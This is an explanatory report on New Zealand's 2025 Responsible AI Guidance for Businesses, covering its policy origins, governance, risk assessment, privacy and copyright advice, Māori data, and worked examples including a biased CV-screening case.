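# New Zealand's Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses (2025)

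## What the guidance is and the OECD principles behind it

The Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses is a voluntary handbook on how New Zealand firms can use and build artificial intelligence (AI) in a trustworthy way. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), the government department responsible for economic growth and business policy, published it on 8 July 2025. The government released the country's first national AI strategy, "New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with Confidence" (the Strategy), on the same day. MBIE announced both in *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available* (2025).

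*New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (MBIE, 2025) sets out the government's aim to increase the use of AI in private business. In the foreword, Shane Reti, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, cites a Microsoft estimate that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038. The government chose to promote AI adoption over building large models, because building them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and takes data that big technology companies mostly control. It also chose to rely on existing laws and guidance instead of a general AI statute, a "light-touch" policy that remains disputed.

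The guidance is the part of the package that firms can act on. In a paper that MBIE released as *Going for Growth* (2025), Reti told Cabinet colleagues that the guidance would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important".

### From the Cabinet decision to publication

The guidance goes back to June 2024, when Reti's predecessor, Judith Collins, asked Cabinet to agree on an overall approach to AI. In her paper, released by MBIE as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she said she had asked the ministry for "risk management-based guidance to firms". She argued that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they were unsure what the rules would be, and cited a 2021 survey in which only 28% of businesses agreed they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications.

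On 26 June 2024 the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee agreed to most of what Collins proposed. According to the minute, also released by MBIE, ministers chose a "proportionate and risk-based approach" and preferred existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. "Proportionate" means that the response to a risk depends on its likelihood, its magnitude and the context of use. Ministers also agreed to promote the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law but thought the timetable too slow, since organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance. The guidance for businesses was published a year later.

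In reply to a request under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom-of-information law, MBIE (2025) released two drafts of the Strategy, from April and May 2025. The drafting of the guidance itself is not public. The chapters of the May draft follow five OECD policy principles, and the guidance appears as one of several tools for an "enabling policy environment", next to toolkits and international standards. The central chapter of the published Strategy is instead organised by barrier, and the guidance is the government's answer to one of them, the worry among businesses that AI is complex, risky and ethically fraught.

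The May draft also had four success indicators, including the rate at which private firms use AI. MBIE dropped them from the published version. None of the four would have shown whether businesses read the guidance or followed it.

Cabinet agreed to publish the Strategy on 30 June 2025. The minute, which MBIE later released, contains no separate decision on the guidance. Reti had described the guidance to ministers as an "operational MBIE document" and offered to share it with any who were interested.

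MBIE wrote the guidance with the Government Chief Digital Office and other agencies. MBIE says in *Continuing the conversation* that it consulted members of the Executive Council and Governance Working Group of the AI Forum, the main industry body for AI in New Zealand. It also thanks the employers' group BusinessNZ, the technology association NZTech, Tech Users Alliance NZ, and Copyright Licensing NZ, whose planned licence for AI developers the guidance mentions. The acknowledgements name no trade union or Māori organisation, although MBIE does not present the list as complete.

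### The adoption problem

The Strategy's case for action rests on two surveys from 2024. Datacom, a technology services company, found that 67% of larger New Zealand businesses used some form of AI, up from 48% a year earlier. By contrast, a survey by the telecommunications company Spark and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research found that 68% of small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. MBIE compared that with an Australian figure of 38%. The comparison is rough because the Australian survey asked a slightly different question, counting firms that were not planning to adopt AI.

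The Strategy's 2024 figure of 67% for larger firms (Datacom itself gives 66%) is now well out of date. Datacom (2025) surveyed 200 senior business leaders and found that 87% of organisations used AI, and Datacom (2026) put the figure at 91%. But much of this use is shallow. In the 2026 survey, 81% of organisations were still exploring or implementing AI and 15% were scaling it across the organisation. The share using it to transform core operations had fallen from 8% to 4%.

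The newer evidence on smaller firms is less exact. MBIE's *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* summarises a study the ministry commissioned, which found high awareness of AI tools but large differences in adoption and confidence between businesses. For the economy as a whole, the International Monetary Fund's *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge* rates AI use as relatively high by the standards of advanced economies, which contradicts the idea that New Zealand lags its peers.

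The problem has changed since MBIE wrote the guidance. Most larger organisations no longer need persuading to try AI, but it is unclear how well they use it and whether small firms will adopt it too. The rise in AI use since 2024 is poor evidence that the guidance worked, because use was already climbing steeply before it came out.

### The five principles

The OECD AI Principles were the first agreement between governments on AI. According to the Strategy, 42 countries, including New Zealand, support them. They are not binding. Collins's 2024 paper calls them "soft law", meaning that nobody enforces them, but the countries that sign up are strongly expected to put them into practice, and the OECD reviews their progress. The OECD revised the principles in May 2024 after a scheduled five-yearly review, weeks before the Cabinet committee endorsed them.

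The OECD text contains five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and workforce skills, and five "values-based" principles for anyone who builds or uses AI. The recommendations shaped the drafts of the Strategy. According to MBIE's *About this guidance*, the guidance draws on the values-based principles. MBIE does not match each principle to a chapter, so the right-hand column here is an interpretation of where the advice falls.

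| OECD principle | In plain words | Where the guidance takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI should do people and the environment some good | Advice on purpose and on affected groups |
| Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI should respect the law and people's rights, and treat people fairly | Legal obligations, privacy, training data |
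| Transparency and explainability | People should know when AI is involved, and be able to understand and challenge a result | Stakeholder interactions, record-keeping, transparency checklist |
| Robustness, security and safety | AI should work reliably and stand up to errors and attacks | Cybersecurity, model testing |
| Accountability | Somebody should answer for the system throughout its life | Governance roles, risk management, human review of decisions |

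The guidance matches the OECD principles closely on security and accountability, where the principles resemble things that firms already do. MBIE's *Governance and accountability*, for instance, advises businesses to document who is in charge of what, and *Supporting capabilities* recommends a security risk assessment and an incident response plan. The match is loosest on inclusive growth and sustainability, which have no chapter of their own. Environmental issues appear in the list of risks to consider and as an example of an indirect cost to weigh before adopting AI.

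MBIE also lists several "New Zealand values and interests" it took into account. Most put OECD themes or government policy into local terms: room for experimentation, a fair spread of benefits, care for New Zealanders' data, and sustainability for a small island nation. The new element is respect for te reo Māori (the Māori language), Māori imagery, tikanga (customary practice), mātauranga (knowledge) and Māori data, as none of the OECD's five headings mentions indigenous peoples.

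MBIE's *Data and modelling* defines Māori data broadly, as digital or digitisable information or knowledge "about, from or connected to Māori", including data on people, language, culture and places. It warns that an AI system may misrepresent this material, turn it into a commodity, ignore the protocols around it or reinforce harmful stereotypes. MBIE recommends safeguards, consultation and attention to culture, and links to fuller guidance from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. As a model to follow, it cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori media charity that used ethically sourced archive recordings to build a speech recognition system that transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy.

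It is less clear how far this applies to an ordinary business. MBIE says that handling Māori data "may warrant special considerations", which leaves much to the firm's judgment, and the short version of the guidance covers the subject in one line.

### What counts as AI, and who the guidance is for

MBIE takes its definitions from the OECD. Its *Artificial Intelligence glossary* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Generative AI (GenAI) creates new content, such as text, images, video or music, from patterns in existing data. MBIE counts chatbots as AI, but also fraud detection, inventory management, facial recognition and the rule-based systems that have been around for decades, so a firm that has never used ChatGPT may still be using AI in MBIE's sense. In the guidance,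 an asterisk marks advice that applies only to GenAI.

The glossary describes developers, deployers and users under the heading of AI "actors". Developers create a system, which includes gathering data, choosing a model and testing it. Deployers put a system into operation in their business. Users work with a system that somebody else has deployed. If a software company builds a customer-service chatbot and a retailer puts it on its website, the software company is the developer, the retailer is the deployer, and the shoppers who type questions into it are users. One business can hold more than one role. MBIE also counts sellers of AI products as actors.

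MBIE addresses the guidance to every New Zealand business, including sole traders, non-profits and individual professionals. It expects most of them to be users or deployers of AI and wrote the guidance with those roles in mind. Government departments have their own version from the Government Chief Digital Officer.

### Three layers and a quickstart

The guidance has three layers. The first covers why a business wants to use AI. The second, which MBIE introduces in *Good business foundations for responsible Artificial Intelligence*, covers functions that many firms already have, such as legal compliance, risk management, procurement, cybersecurity, privacy, staff training and communication with customers. On this view, using AI responsibly mostly means extending these functions. The third layer covers problems particular to AI. MBIE's *Artificial Intelligence system specific considerations*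 lists training data, model testing, the use of GenAI, and the role of people in work that AI supports.

Businesses can decide how much each part of the guidance matters to them based on their customers, goals and place in the supply chain, though MBIE recommends reading all of it. This flexibility suits guidance meant for businesses as different as banks and plumbers, but it also means that two firms could both say they follow it while doing quite different things.

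For those who will not read the whole there is MBIE's *Quickstart*, a single page for businesses that use AI tools. It has six instructions:

- be clear on how AI can help
- pick the right tool
- assess and manage risk
- protect information
- build skills
- be accountable and transparent

Each has a label pointing to the relevant topics in the full text. Two MBIE checklists go with the guidance, one on procurement and one on what deployers should disclose.

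### Settling the purpose first

MBIE's *Understanding your 'why' for Artificial Intelligence* asks a business to work out what it wants AI to achieve before it chooses a system. The purpose must be lawful and must not intrude on human or commercial rights, including privacy. To find a suitable use, MBIE suggests looking for inefficient or repetitive tasks, checking what data the business could lawfully process, drawing on the views of the people affected, studying similar cases in the industry and asking peers. It also recommends a cost-benefit analysis that includes indirect costs, and experiments in a "sandbox", a test setting isolated from real operations.

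An accounting practice, for example, might want a chatbot to answer routine client emails. It would ask whether enough of the emails are alike for a chatbot to save time, whether it may lawfully enter client records into the tool, and what the tool would cost, including staff time to check the answers. It could then test the chatbot on old emails before using it with clients.

Beyond individual projects, MBIE suggests that people from across the business agree on their priorities and values for AI, principles for decisions about data, and a common vocabulary. It also suggests checking the result against existing policies on information security, data permissions, legal compliance and privacy. A firm of three people could presumably do this in one conversation.

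The advice is sensible and rather general. MBIE opens with the ways AI could add value, and most of its suggestions help a business find a use for AI. Only the cost-benefit analysis seems likely to lead a business to decide against using it. In the introduction, MBIE also promises attention to "continuous monitoring and improvement" in this layer, but the chapter contains no step on either. Nor does MBIE ask the business to decide beforehand what result would count as failure. The closest it comes is under risk in the quickstart, where it tells businesses to think about what they will do if they want to stop using the tool.

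## Governance, risk assessment and privacy

Once a business has decided what it wants AI to do, it has to decide who will be accountable for the system. MBIE defines governance as clear lines of oversight across the whole business, so that the people who buy a tool, work with it and handle complaints about it know who makes which decisions.

### Who is responsible

MBIE suggests that businesses draw on eight kinds of expertise: a senior lead for AI or ethics, and people who know about security, data governance, technology, law, privacy, staff training and communications. For example, the security specialist looks for weaknesses in the system, while the communications person explains the firm's use of AI to customers and handles their queries. The group shares information, makes decisions and writes the firm's AI policies. On larger projects, MBIE suggests also involving people from outside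 the business, such as through Māori representation.

Few New Zealand firms employ eight such people. The law firm Simpson Western reports in *Using AI in your business* (2025) that the guidance recommends a team with diverse skills whatever the size of the business, but MBIE says only that a team "can be useful" if the firm can assemble one. It adds that AI may be only part of someone's job. In a firm of five, the owner might approve tools and handle complaints, the office manager might look after privacy and records, and an outside IT contractor might check security. The drawback is that the owner would be judging tools they chose to buy.

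MBIE asks firms to write these responsibilities down so that everybody knows their role. Good oversight also lets a business show customers, partners or outside reviewers that it uses AI responsibly. Small firms have another reason to keep a written record, though MBIE does not mention it. If one person holds three of the roles and leaves, the firm may have no other record of who was responsible for what.

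Smaller firms can find a shorter version on business.govt.nz, the government's advice website for small businesses. Its governance advice is to tell staff when they may use AI, how to use it, and when a human needs to step in. The site also recommends a short list of approved tools. AI Forum New Zealand advises firms starting from scratch to find out first where their staff may already be using AI, which seems wise now that the tools are so common.

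### Assessing risk from planning to retirement

MBIE wants businesses to take a "balanced approach" to risk. A firm should consider how it uses AI, what could go wrong, who would be affected, and how much risk it is willing and able to take. MBIE gives some common examples: leaks of confidential information, unfair treatment of people, failure to tell customers about AI, and decisions based on GenAI "hallucinations", meaning false but credible output. It advises firms to start the process early and repeat it regularly.

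The process follows the AI life cycle. The *Glossary of AI terms* on digital.govt.nz, part of the companion guidance for the public service, divides that cycle into planning, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. MBIE's advice is spread over several chapters but fits these phases fairly well.

During planning, the business works out who the system will affect and how to reduce any harm to them. MBIE calls this a stakeholder impact assessment. The business also lists the laws that apply and asks its IT security staff whether the system is suitable. It can then rate each risk by its likelihood and potential damage, and choose safeguards to match.

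The developer does most of the data collection and model building. A deployer cannot redo this work, so it has to ask the supplier what data went into the model and how well the model performs. Deployers may also be responsible for testing, because MBIE expects developers or deployers to be satisfied before release that a system works adequately, reliably and safely. For a buyer, the practical way to test a system is a trial kept apart from the firm's other systems.

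MBIE advises businesses to test AI tools frequently and monitor them actively after launch, and to give people a clear way to report weaknesses. If monitoring reveals a new problem, the business has to assess the risk again. MBIE gives the least advice on retiring a tool, suggesting only that businesses think ahead about how to stop using it and move the data elsewhere.

Several outside tools can help with parts of this process:

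- The MIT AI Risk Repository, a free catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts AI risks into categories. A firm can use it to look for risks it has missed.
- The Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit comes from Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. According to Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment User Guide*, its questionnaire has twelve parts, including human oversight, partnership with Māori, privacy, and safety. Stats NZ wrote it for government agencies, but MBIE thinks businesses will find it helpful too.
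- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation manages its AI as a whole.

MBIE also links to an ordinary risk management worksheet on business.govt.nz, which is probably where most small firms should start. A twelve-part questionnaire makes sense for a lender that scores loan applicants, but it is a lot of work for a café that wants help with its social media posts.

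### What the firm still has to decide

MBIE leaves each business to judge how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how much risk to accept, which parts of the guidance apply and when the safeguards are good enough. It does not turn the government's "proportionate" approach into risk levels with a set of safeguards for each.

There is a good argument for leaving this open, because the same chatbot is fairly harmless at a florist and potentially dangerous at a pharmacy, and a rule written for chatbots in general would suit neither business. But the law firm Duncan Cotterill points out in *New Zealand releases 'Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses'* that businesses still have to turn the recommendations into action and choose their own safeguards. Bell Gully, another law firm, warns in *NZ's AI strategy* that applying the recommendations can be complex. Both firms sell this sort of help,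 but they are right that the guidance leaves the hardest judgments to its readers.

A more serious problem is that the risk a business accepts may fall on other people. When a landlord uses an AI tool to screen tenants, a mistake that denies an applicant a home wastes only a little of the landlord's time. The landlord's appetite for risk is therefore a poor guide to how careful to be. A stakeholder impact assessment would at least cover the applicants, but the guidance is voluntary, so the landlord can skip the assessment or ignore its result.

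The advice on business.govt.nz is more definite, though still rough, and an owner could apply it in an afternoon. Before using AI for a new task, staff should ask whether the risk is low or higher. If it is low, they can go ahead. Otherwise they should slow down, tighten control of the data and get a review. The site also names some triggers for treating a tool as higher risk. If it stores or processes personal information overseas, for instance, the firm should do extra checks on the supplier.

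### Keeping records and choosing a supplier

Besides its checklists on procurement and transparency, MBIE has one on records. MBIE's *Recordkeeping checklist* recommends an inventory entry for each AI system, with up to ten kinds of information. They include:

- the system's purpose and intended uses
- who is accountable for it
- the laws that apply
- the risks and the safeguards against them
- what the system can and cannot do, with test results
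- how people can oversee and control it
- its technical details, including training data
- the dates and results of any audits

MBIE expects these records to help businesses answer questions from customers and auditors, especially if they operate overseas. The list oddly omits incidents and complaints. Firms would benefit from recording these too, since past failures are among the best evidence of where future ones will occur.

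Buyers will find some of the technical details hard to obtain. MBIE suggests looking for a "model card", a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data sources, performance and possible biases. The rest has to come from the supplier, and MBIE's *AI procurement checklist* sets out what to find out before signing. In substance it covers these points:

| Subject | What the buyer should understand |
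|---|---|
| Supplier | Its reputation, ability and legal compliance, and any published claims that it infringed somebody's rights |
| Training data | Whether the supplier obtained it lawfully and whether it is relevant to New Zealand |
| The buyer's own data | Where the supplier stores it, how it protects, uses and destroys it, and who owns the inputs and outputs |
| Performance | Results for accuracy and bias, and how the supplier will monitor and maintain the system |
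| Cost | The full price, including computing charges, heavy use and continuing support |
| Vendor lock-in | Whether the buyer can change supplier and take its data along |
| Failure | How the system could fail or come under attack, and what help the supplier would give |

Suppliers may not be fully transparent about how they charge for computing power, so a tool that looks cheap in a trial can become expensive once customers use it heavily.

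A small firm on a standard subscription with a large overseas company can rarely negotiate any of this. But MBIE only asks the buyer to "understand" these matters, and a firm that dislikes the answers can choose another supplier. MBIE also wants deployers to tell suppliers how they expect to use a system and to report faults and incidents, using made-up sample data if necessary to keep customers' details inside the business. For more detail, it points to guides from the industry body, AI Forum New Zealand, whose *AI Procurement Guide* covers choosing an application and protecting the data that goes into and comes out of it.

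### Security

According to MBIE, the security risk of a system depends on what information it can access, who may use it, who built it, whether it shares data outside the business, and how motivated an attacker would be. GenAI has some risks of its own, as it may reveal confidential information or write code with security flaws. Attackers may also manipulate it with crafted instructions, corrupt the data it relies on, or overload it until it stops working.

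MBIE recommends mostly familiar remedies, which are to consider security from the design stage, check any code that AI writes, and prepare to detect and contain a breach. Simpson Western warns that AI tools that search a company's files can find documents an ordinary employee would never have come across. It advises businesses to set access permissions for each role before switching on such a tool.

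Firms should take particular care with AI agents, which can send emails, update records or move files without a person doing each step. According to business.govt.nz, agents often need wide access, their mistakes can be hard to undo, and some keep no clear log of what they did. If a tool only drafts an email, someone can catch an error before the customer sees it.

### Privacy

Much of the privacy advice is based on binding law. The Privacy Act 2020 requires any business that handles personal information to have a privacy officer, who makes sure the business complies, answers people who ask to see or correct their information, and works with the Privacy Commissioner when somebody complains. In a small firm, the owner can fill this role.

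Ordinary uses of AI can conflict with several of the Act's information privacy principles. Bell Gully's *AI and Privacy in New Zealand* highlights two. Principle 8 requires a business to take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate before using it, which is difficult when a chatbot may have invented the information. Principle 10 generally limits the use of information to the purpose for which the business collected it. A gym that collected members' attendance records to run its classes may therefore breach this principle if it later feeds them to an AI system that predicts who will cancel.

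MBIE recommends "privacy by design", which means building protection into a product or process from the start. A business first classifies its data to identify which parts are personal. Duncan Cotterill reports that the guidance also recommends a privacy impact assessment at the design stage, to work out what personal information a project will use, how that could harm people, and what would reduce the harm. Businesses should also document their legal basis for collecting, using and storing training data.

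The Privacy Commissioner asks for more than MBIE does. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *AI and the Information Privacy Principles* lists expectations that include approval by senior leaders, a privacy impact assessment before the business uses a tool, and a review of whether generative AI is necessary at all. MBIE's one-page quickstart, *Businesses using AI tools*, warns that tools may retain what staff type into them and that the firm could lose some control over this information. The Commissioner, by contrast, expects the business to make sure that the tool does not retain or disclose personal information. A firm that reads only the quickstart could easily miss this stricter expectation.

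The checklist on business.govt.nz prompts owners to consider whether they can leave personal details out, whether a paid version of an AI tool offers better security, and whether they can stop the supplier from using their data to improve it. For example, an employee who wants help replying to an angry customer can usually delete the customer's name and address first.

MBIE also warns that using "publicly available" personal information can be unethical or illegal in some contexts, and that customers may resent "web scraping", the automated copying of material from websites. The warning covers the data users give to an AI system as well as the data developers train it on, so it applies to a recruiter who pastes a candidate's social media profile into a chatbot.

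Two changes to the law since July 2025 add to this advice. One concerns biometrics, such as facial recognition. In September 2025 MBIE noted that the Privacy Commissioner's biometric code was now law under the Privacy Act. The code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses, and businesses that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. A shop that wants to scan customers' faces must now, by law, have reasonable grounds to believe that the scanning is necessary and proportionate, whereas the guidance leaves proportionality to the firm's judgment.

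The other change affects far more businesses. Since 1 May 2026, the Privacy Amendment Act 2025 has required a business that obtains personal information from someone other than the person concerned to take reasonable steps to tell that person, subject to exceptions. A retailer that buys a list of potential customers to analyse with AI can no longer assume that the seller has told them.

### Copyright and Māori data

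Several parties may have claims over a dataset even after personal details are removed from it. For example, an elder may have a privacy interest in an old radio recording in which they describe the history of a river. The broadcaster may own the copyright, and the elder's hapū (a kinship group within an iwi, or tribe) may regard the knowledge as belonging to the whole group. Permission from one of these parties does not count as permission from the others.

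MBIE tells businesses to check the copyright licence for each source of data. Even open datasets can come with conditions, such as crediting the creator or avoiding commercial use. A website's terms may forbid scraping or AI training, so a developer that copies the site could face claims for both breach of contract and copyright infringement. Businesses that only use AI also need to check their inputs and outputs. Duncan Cotterill notes that material typed into a system may belong to somebody else, and that the output may be too close to an existing work or may not qualify for copyright protection.

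MBIE lists four ways to get permission. A business can deal directly with a publisher or other rights holder, take out a collective licence covering many works, buy through an online marketplace, or choose a model whose developer used only licensed material. MBIE's examples of the last option, which it does not necessarily endorse, include Adobe's Firefly Video Model and a product from Pro Rata AI, which passes half its revenue to the rights holders whose work contributed to an answer. Most small firms will never negotiate with a publisher, so choosing a suitable model is their only realistic option.

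Māori may have broader claims over data. MBIE links to data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI*, which explains that many Māori consider data a taonga (treasured thing) that belongs to the whānau (extended family), hapū and iwi as well as to the individual. Māori data sovereignty is the right of Māori to collect and own their data and to choose who uses it. *Māori Data and AI* advises businesses to involve Māori early, find out whether any material is tapu (sacred or restricted), avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission, and have a plan for abandoning a tool that proves harmful.

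Privacy law may not protect a Māori place name or traditional story, because it covers identifiable individuals and such material may identify nobody. Copyright is also a poor fit, since it expires and usually belongs to a particular author or company. Duncan Cotterill mentions some protection elsewhere in intellectual property law, which helps to prevent patents and trade marks that Māori would find offensive. But that protection does little about training data, so businesses often have to act on good advice without a clear legal duty to do so.

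Te Hiku Media's speech recognition system shows that a model can be built with ethically sourced recordings. According to MBIE, the model now runs Kaituhi, a bilingual transcription service. An ordinary firm would find this example hard to follow, because Te Hiku is a Māori organisation and built the model itself. A company that buys a general-purpose chatbot will probably never learn what Māori material was used to train it.

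### A chatbot for a tool-hire company

Suppose a tool-hire company with eight staff wants to buy a chatbot to answer questions on its website. The owner takes responsibility for it. The office manager, who is already the privacy officer, keeps the records, and the IT contractor looks into security.

They first identify the people affected, namely the customers and the two employees who now answer the phone. Then they list what could go wrong. The chatbot might give the wrong closing time, which is fairly likely but does little harm. It might also give bad advice on using a chainsaw, which is less likely but could seriously injure someone. They decide that the chatbot should pass every safety question to a member of staff.

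The company compares two products. The cheaper one stores conversations overseas and uses them to train the supplier's models. The owner chooses the more expensive one, which does neither and lets the company download its records if it leaves. In the privacy impact assessment, the office manager finds that the chatbot needs a booking number but not a driver's licence, so the company uses a notice above the chat box to ask customers not to enter one. The manager also wants to upload the manufacturers' brochures and writes to ask their permission. The company holds no Māori data that it knows of, but it will seek advice if it later wants the chatbot to answer in te reo Māori.

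Before launch, the staff test the chatbot on 200 old customer questions without connecting it to the booking system. It answers 188 correctly. MBIE gives no figure for how accurate a chatbot should be, so the owner reads the twelve mistakes and has to decide whether 94% is enough. Eleven are about opening hours on public holidays, which the supplier can fix. In the twelfth, the chatbot said there was no charge for damaged equipment. The owner adds damage charges to the subjects that go straight to staff, launches the chatbot, and asks the office manager to read a sample of its conversations every Friday.

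## Bias, transparency and human oversight

MBIE also gives advice on bias, transparency and human oversight, because an AI system can treat people badly even under good governance. Bias concerns whether a system's outputs are fair to people, transparency concerns what the business tells them, and oversight concerns who can catch and correct errors. A business can be transparent about using a biased system. For example, a lender could tell every customer that software scores their application, even though the software marks down people from certain suburbs.

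MBIE's glossary has an unusual definition of bias, under which an AI system needs some bias because it has to treat different situations differently. The harmful kind is "unfairness", meaning unjustified differences in treatment that favour or disadvantage certain groups. A fraud detector that flags a card used in two countries within an hour is biased in this sense, but hardly unfair. In the chapters, MBIE mostly uses "bias" in its ordinary sense of a harmful slant.

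Transparency in this sense is different from "explainability", which the glossary defines as helping people to understand how a system reached a result so that they can challenge it. An employer is being transparent when it tells job applicants that software will read their CVs, but explainability would mean telling an applicant why the software gave her a low score, which is usually much harder.

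### How bias gets into a system

MBIE traces bias mainly to training data, which sometimes leaves people out. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) quotes an example from MBIE of a facial recognition model for use in New Zealand, which would probably work better if its training images represented the country's population. In other cases the data accurately records unfair decisions, and a model trained on it will repeat the unfairness and may amplify it.

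Gaps in training data and records of unfair decisions need different remedies. Adding photographs of people missing from the data should help a facial recognition model, but adding more records of the same unfair decisions will not make a hiring model fairer. MBIE asks for data that is accurate, complete, relevant and representative, which helps more with gaps than with past unfairness.

Duncan Cotterill notes that businesses should also document how they modified the data and any biases they know of. MBIE says the right kind of testing depends on what the system is for, and mentions accuracy, privacy and explainability as things businesses might test. If the results are poor, developers can train the model further or filter its outputs. One reason to keep monitoring a system after launch is what MBIE calls "data drift". The data a system receives changes over time, so a model that worked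 well at first can get worse even if nobody modifies it.

### The BigBuild case

MBIE's main example of bias is BigBuild, a fictional construction firm that wants to hire faster. The case is realistic. *AI-assisted hiring*, by the law firm Simpson Grierson, reports that employers use AI to rank CVs and sometimes to predict a candidate's "fit" from past hiring data.

BigBuild tries out a tool that scans CVs for skills, experience and key words, ranks them, and filters out those below a threshold. After a risk assessment, the firm tells applicants about the AI and has a person review every shortlisted application. Fifty people apply for a job, half of them women. Of the ten on the shortlist, three are women.

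| | Applied | Shortlisted | Filtered out | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| Men | 25 | 7 | 18 | 28% |

Men were more than twice as likely to get through. That looks damning, but ten is a small number. Suppose BigBuild had drawn the ten names from a hat. There are about 10.27 billion ways to choose ten people from fifty, and about 1.48 billion of them include three women or fewer:

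P(3 or fewer women) = [C(25,0)·C(25,10) + C(25,1)·C(25,9) + C(25,2)·C(25,8) + C(25,3)·C(25,7)] / C(50,10) ≈ 0.14

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A draw that ignored gender would therefore produce a shortlist with this few women about one time in seven, and one with two women or fewer nearly 4% of the time. A random draw is also only a rough benchmark, because a good tool chooses on merit, and the women who applied might have been stronger or weaker than the men on average.

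More rounds would show whether luck explains the result. If the same result occurred in five rounds in a row, 15 of the 50 people shortlisted would be women. Random draws would produce a total that low less than once in 500 tries, so luck would be a poor explanation. But by then the tool would have turned away 110 women, and a small firm that hires twice a year might never collect enough data to tell.

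BigBuild got better evidence from the complaints. Some of the rejected women wrote to question the results, and when the firm evaluated their applications, it found them at least as deserving as those on the shortlist. Because the firm compared actual applications, this finding did not depend on sample size. It showed that the tool had made mistakes, though a few bad rejections could still have had a cause other than gender.

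The investigation found that the cause was the model's training data, which consisted of records of past "successful hires". Women were underrepresented in these records, probably because of past human bias and wider social factors. BigBuild had given the tool "gender blind" CVs, but other details revealed the applicants' gender. The tool favoured words more common on men's CVs, such as "executed", and marked down "supported" and "co-ordinated", which were more common on women's. Career gaps, volleyball and attendance at a girls' school also lowered women's rankings.

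Removing gender from the CVs therefore did not make the tool fair. It could even have made the problem harder to find, because the reviewer had to know how many women had applied to spot the imbalance. A firm that wants to check for bias may need to keep some applicant information that it hides from the tool, and meet the privacy duties that apply to that information.

### The forty applications nobody read

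BigBuild put its human reviewer at the wrong stage, after the tool had already cut the applicants to a shortlist of ten. The reviewer could reject weak candidates on the shortlist but never saw any strong ones the tool had ranked too low. The tool had in effect made the final decision on the other forty people, 22 of them women.

The reviewer noticed the problem because gender was fairly easy to see on the shortlist and BigBuild had a goal for it. If the tool had instead marked down people with a disability, who might not mention it on a CV, the reviewer could easily have missed the problem.

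BigBuild sensibly apologises, pauses the tool and works with the provider to retrain it on more representative data audited for bias. It also introduces a wider range of "success profiles", the descriptions of what a good candidate looks like, and lowers the threshold so more applications reach a person. It then keeps monitoring the tool and gives feedback to the developer.

Retraining will help only if the new data avoids the problems of the old data. Construction employs far more men than women, so data that accurately represents the industry would still contain few women. Adding women hired by the same managers for the same reasons might not help much either, because the model would still learn those managers' preferences. The new success profiles seem more promising because they change what the tool looks for, but whoever writes them could reintroduce the old preferences.

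Lowering the threshold is the easiest change, but its effect is also the easiest to overestimate. If it doubled the shortlist to twenty and the ranking stayed equally skewed, six women and fourteen men would get through, and no person would read the other nineteen women's applications. The firm would also lose some of the time it bought the tool to save.

Someone could also read a random sample of the rejected applications, which would take little time. If five of the forty deserved a place on the shortlist, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 78% of the time. Before launch, BigBuild could have tested the tool with pairs of CVs that differed only in a word such as "executed" or "supported". The case mentions neither check, and it doesn't say whether BigBuild reconsidered the wrongly rejected women for the job, which would presumably have mattered more to them than an apology.

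### What to tell people

MBIE's *AI transparency for deployers checklist* sorts what a business might disclose into three tiers, with firmer wording for the more important items.

| Tier | What the business discloses |
|---|---|
| "Should aim to be transparent about" | Why and how it uses AI; when people or their data interact with AI or AI-generated content; when this may influence a decision about a person or group |
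| "Also useful to set out" | How it chose the system; where the training data came from; how well the system performs; how it monitors the system; the risks and how it manages them; its AI and data policies; how to give feedback, complain or ask for a correction |
| "Additionally, consider" | What data it uses; how it looks after data quality, security and, where appropriate, sovereignty; where it stores the data; whether people can have data corrected or erased; its governance, including any consultation with Māori |

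BigBuild appears to have met most of the top tier by telling applicants that AI was involved in shortlisting, but this disclosure did not protect them from the tool. The case mentions no other way to apply, and someone who needs work will rarely withdraw because software would screen their CV.

The notice had some value afterwards, because the women who wrote in knew from it that there was an AI result to question. But each applicant could see only her own rejection, and only BigBuild could see that 22 of the 25 women had been rejected. A firm that relies on complaints to find its mistakes is therefore depending on the people with the least information.

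MBIE puts the way to complain in the middle tier, among things that are merely useful. For decisions about people it belongs in the top tier, since the women's letters led BigBuild to evaluate applications the tool had rejected. The checklist also leaves out the reasons for an individual result, so a business could disclose everything on it and still be unable to tell an applicant why she was rejected.

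Labels on AI-generated content have limits too. The guidance notes the growing use of watermarks and disclaimers, according to *New Zealand issues long-awaited guidance for businesses on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the intellectual property firm AJ Park. MBIE explains that often only software can detect a watermark, so a customer looking at a picture may still need a plain sentence beside it saying that it is AI-generated.

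### When a person should decide

MBIE's quickstart is firmer on human oversight than on most subjects, stating that a human-in-the-loop "is needed" where AI makes or informs important decisions and actions. AJ Park summarises the fuller advice as a warning that AI is a tool and should not be the decision maker.

The scope of the advice depends on which decisions count as important. Simpson Western describes it as covering major decisions that may have a significant or widespread effect on the business. On that reading, BigBuild could leave rejections to the tool, because losing one applicant has very little effect on a construction firm, even though the applicant may miss out on a job. A better test would be how much the decision matters to the person it concerns.

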